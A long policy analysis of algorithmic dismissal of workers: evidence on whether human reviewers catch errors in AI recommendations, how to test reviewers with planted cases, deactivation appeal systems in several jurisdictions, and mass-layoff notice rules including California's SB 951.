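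Unemployment offices do work that resembles dismissal reviews, because they often have to establish why someone left a job. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with officials in Colorado who question both the worker and the employer when their accounts conflict. The researchers built an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions and tested it in a randomised trial on real past cases.

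The questions were much better than those in the historical files, and the officials liked the tool. But officials who worked without it in the same trial did just as well. An employer that compared its new review process only with last year's records could credit the software with an improvement that had another cause, such as staff taking more care during a trial. The experiment tested help with gathering facts, so it doesn't show whether officials would have noticed a wrong recommendation.

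Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefit rules to 125 Los Angeles caseworkers who help people apply for those benefits. One group worked alone, and the others saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's answers. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and varied how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

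Caseworkers who worked alone averaged 49% accuracy, and those who saw suggestions averaged 70%. But on questions where the researchers had planted errors, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with no suggestion. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the unaided group had answered correctly. It dropped by about two-thirds on these, although there were only four such questions.

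The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was right, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They said they followed the suggestions about 70% of the time, and this hardly changed with the suggestions' quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). Years of experience made little difference.

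Research on judges is more encouraging about whether people defer too much to software. In some American courts, judges see a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds that judges often override the scores and that the available studies don't suggest over-reliance. In one sentencing study, the scores' influence declined over time.

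The review also covers the first randomised field trial of such scores, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none. So people with secure authority don't necessarily approve whatever the software recommends. But the trial also gives no sign that judges made better decisions with a score than without one.

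### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed officials' discretion, and a few demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research gave little reason to expect any of these approaches to work, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

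He then argues that an ineffective check does harm of its own. It reassures the public that a flawed system is safe, which reduces the pressure to fix or abandon it. He says it also moves the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

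Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies easily to employers. A company could buy unreliable fraud software, give a clerk 20 flags an hour to approve, and then blame the clerk when an honest worker loses a job. It could still truthfully tell a regulator that a person made every decision. In Uber's case, the Amsterdam appeal judges refused to accept a "purely symbolic" role of this kind, but only after the drivers sued and appealed.

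Later research supports part of Green's view. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. But this is a demanding standard. Human review helps workers if the reviewer and the software together make fewer wrongful terminations than the software alone, even if the reviewer would do better alone.

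Green also finds it ironic that organisations ask people to check software that was bought because it predicts better than they do. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. This is a strong objection when the question is whether a defendant will reoffend or an employee will quit, since the reviewer can't look up the answer. It is weaker when the software's output is about something that already happened. A clerk can see on a map that the restaurant's car park is on the next street, even if the software is better at detecting fraud.

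Some systems, such as Xsolla's activity scores, would remain unfair even with excellent reviewers. Green proposes moving the main check to before an algorithm is adopted. A government agency would have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. Private employers have no obvious equivalent of public approval, but a regulator or workers' representatives could demand the same evidence.

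Green says it is an open question how much training and design could improve human oversight. He therefore doesn't rule out the main reply to his argument, that people can catch errors if their employer gives them the right conditions.

### The conditions for a useful review

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough to make them catch the software's mistakes. Mental load does matter, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier finding that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when it is heavy. But in a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led medical experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and time pressure did not change that rate, though it made the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, but it suggests that a reviewer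 who spends thirty minutes on a score may not do much better than one who spends three.

A reviewer can use extra time to find information the software doesn't have. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers with advice from a language model. In the first 20 rounds, both the participant and the AI received ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, the participant also received a rating for personality fit, which the researchers withheld from the AI. The extra rating raised participants' accuracy by 18 percentage points.

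The gain shrank to 15 points when the AI showed its reasoning at length, although participants knew that it lacked the third rating. The reasoning made them more likely to agree with the AI and less likely to use what only they knew. This is a concern for employers whose software writes a fluent case against a worker instead of giving only a score. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that explanations can still help if they make the claim easy to check. For example, a fraud flag might come with a map showing the restaurant and the courier's location.

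Extra information also has to be relevant. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm, perhaps because they considered details it didn't, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misbehavior. In a dismissal, the worker is often the best source of relevant information, but SB 947 doesn't require a reviewer to ask them.

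A reviewer who finds a mistake must be able to act on it, and Diallo's manager in Los Angeles could not. The court studies show that people with this authority do use it, but judges in the field trial could reject any recommendation and their error rates still didn't improve.

The evidence that reviewers need to be able to refuse without penalty is mostly indirect. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops. They said they represented their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the software should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they process. This advice is sensible, but it is a design principle rather than a tested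 result.

Even a small inconvenience can discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm. If approving a termination takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of writing, a busy reviewer has a reason to approve. An employer could remove that bias by requiring equally detailed written reasons for either decision.

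Experiments that Green cites found that people use an algorithm's advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. A reviewer could read the courier's trip log and message and form a view before learning the fraud score. This helps but doesn't solve the problem, because the people in the experiment by Chen and colleagues decided first and the AI's reasoning still drew them away from what they knew. In dismissal reviews, a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged workers also knows that the software flagged each one before opening the file. Adding some unflagged workers to the queue would hide this.

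*Feedback on past errors.* The professionals in the European study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the software's, had been right. The Los Angeles caseworkers' near-zero correlation shows how badly people can misjudge a tool's accuracy, but neither study tested whether feedback would help. Reviewers of dismissals probably get misleading feedback if their employer doesn't organise it. They may hear about a thief they wrongly cleared if he steals again, but they usually hear nothing more about an honest worker they wrongly dismissed, so they could come to believe that leniency causes all the mistakes. Telling reviewers which of their decisions the company later reversed would partly correct that impression.

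Some reviewers are better than others at catching the machine's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy, West Point, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI was wrong on easy items, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the result doesn't show that training a clerk would reduce errors by as much. Green notes that automation bias has persisted in experiments even after training and explicit instructions to verify the software's output.

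The evidence is strongest for outside information and for deciding first, and weakest for feedback and freedom from penalties. None of these experiments tested all six conditions together in a real dismissal process. An employer that claims to meet all six would still need to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

### An illustrative example: 1,000 flags

Suppose a platform's software flags 1,000 workers for termination in a year, and 50 of the flags are wrong (these numbers are invented). If nobody reviews the flags, 50 people are wrongly terminated. A reviewer who catches 20% of the wrong flags reduces that number to 40, and one who catches 80% reduces it to ten.

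At three minutes a case, reviewing all the flags takes 50 hours. At thirty minutes, it takes 500. If the longer reviews catch 80% of the mistakes, the platform spends 450 extra hours to prevent 30 more wrongful terminations, or 15 hours for each. About two working days of a clerk's time seems reasonable to save someone's livelihood, but the platform pays for that time and the worker gets most of the benefit, so many companies won't choose longer reviews unless a law or a union makes them.

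The platform could also improve the software. If better data cut the wrong flags from 50 to ten, the hurried reviewer who catches only 20% would leave eight wrongful terminations, fewer than the careful reviewer left with the original software. This supports Green's view that an organisation should fix or drop a bad algorithm before relying on people to correct it. Combining the better software with the careful reviewer would leave only two wrongful terminations.

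So far the example assumes that reviewers never clear a guilty worker. Suppose the careful reviewer also mistakenly rejects 5% of the 950 correct flags, or about 48. The platform then wrongly fires ten workers and keeps 48 it should have fired, for a total of 58 errors, compared with 50 if there were no review.

On a simple count of errors, the reviewer has made the system less accurate. But the 40 people who kept their jobs would reasonably disagree, and the platform can investigate the other 48 again if they cause more trouble. Weighing one kind of error against the other is a judgement about fairness, and it depends on the accusation, because wrongly clearing a slow packer does much less harm than wrongly clearing someone who threatens customers.

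### Testing the reviewers

Employers and regulators often look at the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to calculate, and a rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious. Green reports that several official guidance documents treat constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. But three more imaginary firms, each with 1,000 flags, show that a low rate can have very different causes.

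| | Wrong flags | Flags rejected | Wrong flags among those rejected | Wrongful terminations | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Weaker software, hurried reviewer | 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 1% |
| Weaker software, reviewer who rejects at random | 50 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 49 or 50 | 1% |

A regulator who saw only the last column couldn't tell these firms apart. A minimum override rate wouldn't help, because the third reviewer could meet any target by overriding more decisions at random, while the careful reviewer at the first firm might have to clear guilty workers to comply.

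A better test is for the employer to add cases to the review queue that it already knows the correct answer to. Suppose each firm secretly adds 50 wrong flags to the reviewers' normal work. The careful reviewer rejects nearly all of them, the hurried one about ten, and the random one probably none or one. The share each reviewer rejects is an estimate of their catch rate, which the override rate can't provide.

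The firm can then estimate the total number of wrong flags by dividing the number of real ones the reviewer caught by the catch rate. Subtracting those the reviewer caught gives the number that got through. At the second firm, the hurried reviewer caught ten real errors and 20% of the planted ones, so the total is about 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50, and about 40 people wrongly lost their jobs. At the first firm, the total is 10 ÷ 1 = 10, so nobody wrongly lost their job. To use this method, the firm has to investigate the rejected flags to confirm that they were wrong.

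The estimate is rough if there are few planted cases. A reviewer who catches ten out of 50 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 11% to 33%. With two out of ten, the range is about 6% to 51%, which is too wide to be much use. A large platform could collect enough cases in a month, but a small employer that dismisses five people a year couldn't.

Researchers have used planted errors for years. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), some of the clinicians labelling medical notes saw 21 extra suggestions that the researchers knew were wrong. The researchers concluded that experts can correct a model's errors but take less initiative when they have its suggestions. The caseworker experiment in Los Angeles used the same approach, with answers that two specialists had checked independently.

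An employer adapting this method would have to stop each planted case before it reaches payroll or closes an account, so that a reviewer's mistake doesn't dismiss a real person. The cases must also look real, because reviewers will soon recognise invented workers with obvious excuses. Past flags that later proved wrong are a good source once the firm has removed the names, but they include only errors that somebody discovered. If the hardest mistakes were never discovered, the test will make reviewers look better than they are.

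The queue should also include flags known to be correct, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Staff should know that the employer plants cases, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful, which helps if the planting continues but distorts the results if it happens only in the week before an inspection. The employer can also give reviewers the feedback they lack by showing them afterwards which planted cases they missed and what evidence would have revealed the mistake.

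The method works only if there is a right answer. A firm can establish whether a courier shared an account or a scanner was broken, but it is much harder to establish whether a programmer was "unengaged" or a manager's trade-off between speed and quality was fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for European law, where reviewers must protect people's fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. It concludes that for now expert testimony may be the only practical way to prove automation bias. If an employer can't say what would make a flag wrong, it can't test whether its reviewers notice wrong flags, and it has a weak basis for dismissing anyone over one.

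## Do explanations and appeals get people their work back?

To get their work back, wrongly fired workers need to know why they were fired, see the evidence, reach someone who can reverse the decision, and have enough money to live on in the meantime. The order records would be the most useful evidence for the courier who had to wait in a car park, because they would show that every mismatch happened at the same restaurant.

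Some workers lose income without receiving any decision they could appeal. On freelance marketplaces, a worker can fall in the search results until clients stop sending invitations. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that the cause could be falling demand, clients' preferences, a change to the worker's profile or something the platform did, but the worker sees only that the invitations have stopped. Wang suggests keeping records that link changes in ranking to dates, job categories and the work available, so that a reviewer can compare similar periods. Without such records, even a reviewer with full authority can't identify a decision to reverse.

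### What an explanation has to contain

In the case behind the EU's main ruling on explanations, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

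In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining itself properly. The agency added nothing to its explanation, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a year of other scores calculated the same way, so that CK could check her own. The court then asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

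In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the system used. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. A company can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain. For a score like CK's, the court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

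From such an explanation, the courier might learn that the phone was more than 200 metres from the restaurant on six of the last 40 orders, and that the software would have ignored three such orders. The courier could reply the same day with the address of the car park. The court had this use in mind, because it tied the right to an explanation to the rights to respond to an automated decision and contest it.

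Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would expose a business secret, because EU law requires the regulator or court to weigh the interests in each case.

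This is a sensible compromise, but it is slow, and a worker with ten days to appeal can't wait for a judge to examine the platform's fraud rules. A judge who reviews the location data without the courier present also won't learn about the car park.

CK's right to an explanation covers only automated decisions under Article 22, so an employer that can show real human influence over a firing may owe the worker less of an explanation. An explanation also doesn't oblige anyone to change the decision. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, and in February 2025 she was still in court trying to enforce it.

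### Appeals inside the platform

Most deactivated workers have to appeal first to the company that deactivated them. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes this process in the United States, based on 95 interviews across the country and a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Workers generally appeal through the app or by email, and the call-centre staff who answer have little authority to overturn the decision. Forty of the 127 surveyed workers had lost access to an account at least once, temporarily or permanently. Most of the forty said the platform gave no explanation or an inadequate one, and almost all had struggled to understand how to appeal.

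Manjang had the same experience with Uber Eats in Britain, where the staff who answered him couldn't see the records of his face checks. A platform has little commercial reason to do better when it can easily replace a courier, but it has some when drivers are scarce or a wrongful removal might reach the newspapers, as Manjang's did.

A Seattle ordinance in force since January 2025 requires platforms to have a reasonable deactivation policy, investigate fairly and have a person review the decision. Platforms must normally give 14 days' notice, but they can act at once in cases of egregious misconduct. Workers still take a challenge to the platform first, and the city's labour standards office enforces the rules. Uber and Instacart sued, arguing among other things that the ordinance interfered with their freedom of speech. In July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to suspend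 the ordinance, reasoning that it regulates platforms' conduct rather than their speech.

Washington State goes further for ride-hailing drivers, though not for food couriers. A 2022 law uses a small charge on each trip to pay for a driver resource centre, whose staff can represent drivers in appeals. When a driver asks, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and supply the information it relied on, with passengers' identities removed where necessary. If informal talks fail, the dispute can go to a panel that includes a neutral member chosen by both sides. The panel decides whether the company had just cause and can make binding decisions and award back pay.

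The Washington system gives workers almost everything they need to contest a deactivation, including help from someone who has seen many similar cases. A driver who has never appealed before may not realise that a complaint from a drunk passenger needs different evidence from one about a dented door. The main thing the system doesn't provide is an income while the case goes on.

### Australia's tribunal claims

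Since 26 February 2025, many Australian platform workers have been able to challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. They must have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months, and must apply within 21 days unless there are exceptional circumstances. These rules appear in the Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a case against Uber's Australian company.

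The worker must also be "employee-like", meaning a contractor who meets at least two of three conditions: low bargaining power, pay no higher than an employee's for similar work, and little authority over how to do the work. The tribunal considers whether the platform had a valid reason related to the worker's capacity or conduct, and whether it followed a government code on deactivation. It can also consider anything else it finds relevant.

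Hotak drove for Uber in Adelaide. On the night of 24 March 2025 he picked up three passengers, and one of them complained that he had threatened them with a baseball bat. Hotak said he had told them to stop using drugs in his car and get out, and that they had attacked him from behind. He denied having a weapon. He had called the emergency number immediately and reported the incident to the police. Uber sent him a preliminary notice on 29 March, he replied that day, and Uber closed his account on 8 April.

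Uber reopened the account 41 days later, just before it had to file its response with the tribunal. It accepted that it couldn't produce enough evidence to show that the deactivation was fair, but argued that the case should end because Hotak was already driving again. The tribunal disagreed, ordered reactivation anyway, and told the two sides to work out his lost pay.

Without that decision, a platform could have deactivated people on thin evidence, waited to see who applied to the tribunal, and reopened those few accounts before the hearing to avoid paying for the lost weeks. The tribunal also worded its order so that Uber couldn't remove Hotak again before he had rebuilt his six months of qualifying work, according to HR Leader. But it had no power to make Uber delete the passenger's bad review or to award compensation beyond lost pay.

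Uber Eats responded similarly to a courier named Rehman, who applied on 30 December 2025. The company didn't contest that the deactivation was unfair and reopened his account on 20 February 2026, but the parties couldn't agree on lost pay, according to a later Fair Work Commission decision. In both cases the worker got the account back without a ruling on whether the accusation was true. The prospect of having to prove its case seems to have been enough to change the company's mind, but only after the worker had applied.

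Other workers had to wait for a ruling from the Fair Work Commission. In *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), a courier whom customers had accused of sexual misconduct won an order for reactivation 167 days after losing his account. Uber Eats had not followed the code. In *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), a driver won because Uber had breached the code and had not established serious misconduct. *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) also ended in reactivation and an order for lost earnings.

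A worker who did what the platform alleges can still win such a case, as under any fair procedure, if the platform has too little evidence to prove it or skipped a step that the code requires. The number of reactivation orders therefore doesn't measure how many accusations were false.

Drivers don't always win when they challenge a deactivation. *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Federal Court rejected arguments that an Uber driver had prepared with the help of AI. The arguments showed no jurisdictional error, which is roughly a legal mistake serious enough to make a decision invalid. AI tools may help more workers write an appeal, but an appeal that looks professional can still fail to address the question the court has to decide.

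| System | Who decides | What the platform must show | Time limits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's own appeal, with no local law | Platform staff | Whatever its own policy requires | Set by the platform; ten days to appeal at Amazon Flex in 2021 | Reopened account, if the platform agrees |
| Seattle | Platform first; the city enforces the rules | A reasonable policy and a fair investigation | Usually 14 days' notice | Reopened account; penalties if the platform breaks the rules |
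| Washington State, ride-hailing | Panel with a neutral member, if talks fail | Just cause | 30 days for the company's explanation | Binding decision, back pay |
| Australia | Fair Work Commission | Enough evidence that the deactivation was fair | 21 days to apply | Reactivation, lost pay |

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets the shortest fixed deadline for an answer, two weeks, but has the platform review its own decision. Outside decision-makers are more independent and usually slower. The total workload of Australia's tribunal was expected to grow by more than 70% in the three years to mid-2026 while its resources fell, according to an email published by DEWR, Australia's employment department. A right to lost pay helps a driver get through a delay only if someone will lend the driver money against it.

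### Safety, fraud and customers' privacy

Uber's strongest objection to the Australian system is that it puts dangerous drivers back on the road. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes a driver who received three complaints in four months. Passengers said he sped while texting, watching YouTube or using Instagram. Uber's records showed him driving at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone. The driver denied it all, pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips and suggested the passengers had been drunk.

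The tribunal reinstated the driver in September 2026. The passengers had not testified, and the commissioner, Stephen Crawford, thought they might have complained because they disliked him. Crawford wouldn't accept Uber's speed figures without adequate raw data. He also found that Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to respond properly. Uber appealed and asked the tribunal to suspend the order in the meantime. Uber objected that Crawford had relied on the driver's credibility without hearing him live, and had disregarded the risk of revealing who complained.

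The concern about passengers is serious, since a driver may know where a passenger lives, and few people would testify against a stranger over a bad ride. But the speeds didn't depend on the passengers' word. If Uber had good location data for those trips, it could have produced it and let the driver's union, the Transport Workers' Union, examine it. The union called for "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms", but more human judgement wouldn't have settled how fast the car was going, though better records might have.

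Several American companies make a similar safety argument against New York City's new laws. One bans Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. Uber and then Lyft sued, saying the law would force them to keep drivers who endanger the public, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). A federal judge blocked the law. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block.

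A companion law, Local Law 34, would protect delivery workers starting in January 2027. Lebowitz (2026) explains in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* that platforms would have to give advance notice and a reason, try lesser penalties before deactivation and accept an independent appeals process. Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued on 28 October 2026, arguing that the law violates their constitutional right to decide who may use their apps. The delivery workers' group Los Deliveristas Unidos counters the safety argument by saying that couriers who fear deactivation ride faster and take more risks.

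Uber also repeated the argument it had made in Amsterdam that explaining fraud deactivations would help couriers avoid detection. Instacart said that even limited detail about a complaint can reveal which customer made it. This is sometimes true, since a shopper who delivered to only one house on Tuesday afternoon will know who complained about that afternoon, even if the platform removes the name.

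But these objections don't justify withholding the information from everybody. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, a regulator or court sees the disputed material and decides what to pass on, and an independent appeals officer in New York could do much the same. The officer could check a fraud threshold without publishing it, or speak to a frightened customer privately. Workers still couldn't fully answer evidence they hadn't seen, but this kind of review would be better than a form letter.

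Urgency is a better reason for acting before the worker can respond. A platform that receives a credible report of assault shouldn't have to let the driver work for another two weeks, and Seattle allows for this with an exception for egregious misconduct.

Amazon's spokesperson told Lebowitz that deactivations are rare. Amazon deactivated about 2.9% of its roughly 73,400 Flex workers, or some 2,100 people. Instacart reported deactivating about 5% of its 12,000 workers, around 600 people, over the past year. A yearly rate understates the risk to someone who depends on the app for several years. If 5% of workers lost their accounts each year at random, about 23% of those who planned to stay for five years would lose theirs within that time. The published rates also don't show how many of these people appealed or got their accounts back.

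### Why reversal rates mislead

Nearly half of the 40 deactivated workers in the Texas survey said the platform eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. It does show that mistakes happen, since platforms had admitted wrongly accusing perhaps 18 or 19 people out of 127. But the sample wasn't random, and Human Rights Watch says the results don't apply to other workers.

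The share could overstate or understate how often the platforms were wrong. A survey of platform workers is more likely to reach someone who got an account back and is still driving than someone who lost it for good and found other work. That would make clearances look more common than they are. But some workers who were never cleared were probably innocent too, and either gave up or met a reviewer who didn't believe them.

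The success rate for workers who challenge a dismissal depends heavily on which cases are counted. The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* covers ordinary dismissals, not deactivations, and records 4,841 new unfair-dismissal claims by employees in that quarter. The tribunal found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair, so workers won 66% of the cases in which it ruled on fairness. Those 33 wins equal only 0.7% of the claims filed that quarter. Neither percentage measures the share of Australian dismissals that were unfair.

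Most of the missing cases never reached a ruling. The report lists 4,030 as settled without a decision, which could include claims that workers dropped as well as claims that employers paid to end. An employer with a weak case has good reason to settle early, as Uber tried to do with Hotak, so the cases that reach a ruling aren't typical.

Those who won rarely got their jobs back. The tribunal ordered reinstatement in six cases and compensation in 24. Claims that ended in a judgment took 110.5 days on average, and by then many people have found other work or don't want to return to a manager who fired them. Platform workers may be more likely to get their work back, because the deactivation law emphasises reactivation and drivers who return to an app don't have to share an office with anyone.

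The example of 1,000 flags shows the same problem. With the hurried reviewer, the platform removed 990 workers, 40 of them innocent. Suppose 30% of the innocent workers appeal, which is 12 people, and half of them win. Only six of the 40 would then return to work, leaving 34 wrongly removed.

The platform's reversal rate depends mainly on how many guilty workers also appeal. If 95 of the 950 do and all lose, the platform reverses six of 107 appeals, or about 6%. If only 12 guilty workers appeal, it reverses six of 24, or 25%. In both cases the platform wrongly removed 40 of 990 people, about 4%, so the difference in reversal rates comes entirely from how many guilty workers appealed.

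A regulator could estimate the error rate much better by having independent reviewers thoroughly investigate a random sample of all removals, including uncontested ones. If the rate is near 4%, a reasonably precise estimate would require several hundred cases. A large platform removes that many people in a year even in one city.

### Which change would return the most people?

The next table changes the example in different ways. The new percentages are invented, and the options could rank differently with real ones.

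| Change | Innocent workers whose cases get a review | Share who win | Return to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| The platform must prove its case | 12 | 75% | 9 |
| Pay during the appeal, so that twice as many appeal | 24 | 50% | 12 |
| Automatic review that asks for the worker's account | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Automatic review of the same file, replacing appeals | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Automatic review in which the platform must prove its case | 40 | 75% | 30 |

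Shifting the burden of proof to the platform helps only a little on its own. Even if every innocent worker who appealed won, only 12 would return, because the other 28 never appealed. In practice the shift might do more than the table suggests, because workers may appeal more often when they expect to win, and a platform may avoid removing people on weak evidence if it expects to have to prove its case.

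Automatic review reaches the people who don't appeal, whether because they missed the deadline, don't write the language well or assume that nobody will listen. It therefore has the greatest potential to get people their work back, but only if the reviewer learns something new. A second look at the same file would do worse than an ordinary appeal, in which the worker can at least add information missing from the file.

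Reviewing every removal automatically also takes much more time. At thirty minutes a case, reviewing all 990 removals takes 495 hours, compared with about 54 for the 107 appeals. The extra 441 hours get 14 more people reinstated, or roughly 32 hours each. In the earlier example, a careful review before the firing took 15 hours for each wrongful termination it prevented, and those workers never lost any income. A platform that has the capacity to review every removal should usually do so before the removal takes effect, and keep automatic review afterwards for urgent suspensions.

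Pay during an appeal helps even workers who lose, including innocent workers whose reviewers are unsympathetic. Suppose appeals take four weeks. Back pay for the six winners costs the platform 24 weeks' earnings. Paying all 107 appellants while they wait costs 428 weeks' earnings, of which 380 go to people the platform was right to remove. More people in that group would appeal once they knew that an appeal came with a month's pay.

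A cheaper version would start the payments only if the platform missed a short deadline, such as one week. A platform that left complaints with the wrong team, as Uber did with Manjang's, would then have to pay for the delay. The worker would still get no payments during the first week.

Changes that reinstate more innocent workers can also reinstate guilty ones. Suppose that requiring the platform to prove its case lets 10% of the guilty win. With ordinary appeals, nine or ten guilty workers return, along with three additional innocent ones. With automatic review of every removal, 95 guilty workers return, along with 30 innocent ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the accusation. A law could reasonably require less proof to keep a driver suspended after a violent incident than to close a courier's account over a location error, as long as somebody investigates both promptly.

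## Do mass-layoff notice and consultation rules reach cuts chosen by software?

American law requires employers to warn workers before cutting many jobs at once, and European law also requires them to consult the workers' representatives. Both sets of rules date from the last century and depend on how many jobs end at a workplace within a set period, regardless of whether a manager or a computer drew up the list.

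Software can lead to layoffs by taking over work, or it can pick who leaves. At Xsolla it only picked who left. The new American disclosure rules mainly cover jobs that AI replaces, so they wouldn't have required Xsolla to disclose its scores.

### The federal WARN Act

*SB 951* (2026), a bill analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, sets out the thresholds in the federal WARN Act of 1988. Employers with at least 100 full-time employees must give 60 days' written notice before a closure that ends 50 or more jobs within 30 days. They must also give it before a layoff that removes 500 people from one site within 30 days, or at least 50 people if those make up 33% of the full-time staff. An employer could therefore lay off 499 people from a site of 3,000 in a month without giving federal notice, as long as it didn't close a whole unit.

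An employer could stay below these numbers by splitting a layoff into batches, so the act adds together smaller groups of job losses at the same site within any 90 days. The employer can avoid this only by showing that the groups had separate and distinct causes and that it wasn't trying to evade the act. Under Labor Department regulations, employers should look 90 days ahead and 90 days back when they count job losses.

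An employer that breaks the act owes each worker back pay and benefits for up to 60 days, but never for more than half the days the person had worked there. The act bars federal courts from stopping the layoff. So an employer that gives no notice owes roughly the wages it would have paid during the notice period, and loses only the work those employees would have done. Some workers may prefer the money to two more months in a job that is ending. But the state agency that should help them find new work has less time to prepare.

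The employer doesn't have to explain in the notice how it chose the people on the list. If software scored 400 employees and the company laid off the lowest 150, a lawful notice could include the date, the job titles and a phone number without mentioning the scores. A worker whose low score came from a broken scanner would get two months' notice of the layoff but no way to correct the score.

### How SB 951 shrank

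California's version of the act, Cal-WARN, requires 60 days' notice when 50 or more employees at a site with at least 75 lose their jobs within 30 days, whatever share of the staff they are. In 2026 Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes proposed a separate and much stricter law for jobs lost to AI. By the time Governor Newsom signed her bill, SB 951, on 30 September, it only added lines to the existing Cal-WARN notice, as the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) shows.

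| | Draft of 26 March 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | Cal-WARN's existing 60 days |
| Size of layoff | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less, within 12 months | 50 employees within 30 days |
| Who counts | Employees and contractors, at employers of any size | Employees, at sites with 75 or more |
| AI's part in the job losses | The whole or primary cause | The whole cause or a substantial part of it |
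| Details of the technology | The system, who made or sold it, and why the employer uses it | The category or type of system |
| Dismissal during the notice period | Banned at employers with 100 or more workers | No special rule |
| Other vacancies at the company | Displaced workers bid first, at employers with more than 100 workers | No special rule |
| Ending recruitment for an occupation because of AI | Employer must notify the state | State must report on the subject by January 2028 |

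Under the signed law, an employer that already owes a Cal-WARN notice must add details if AI or other automation replaced the jobs. It must give the number, occupation and location of those jobs, the functions the technology will take over, and the type of system. The employer must also state at the top of the notice that it is for a "technology displacement". The state's employment department will publish summaries of the notices and a quarterly total.

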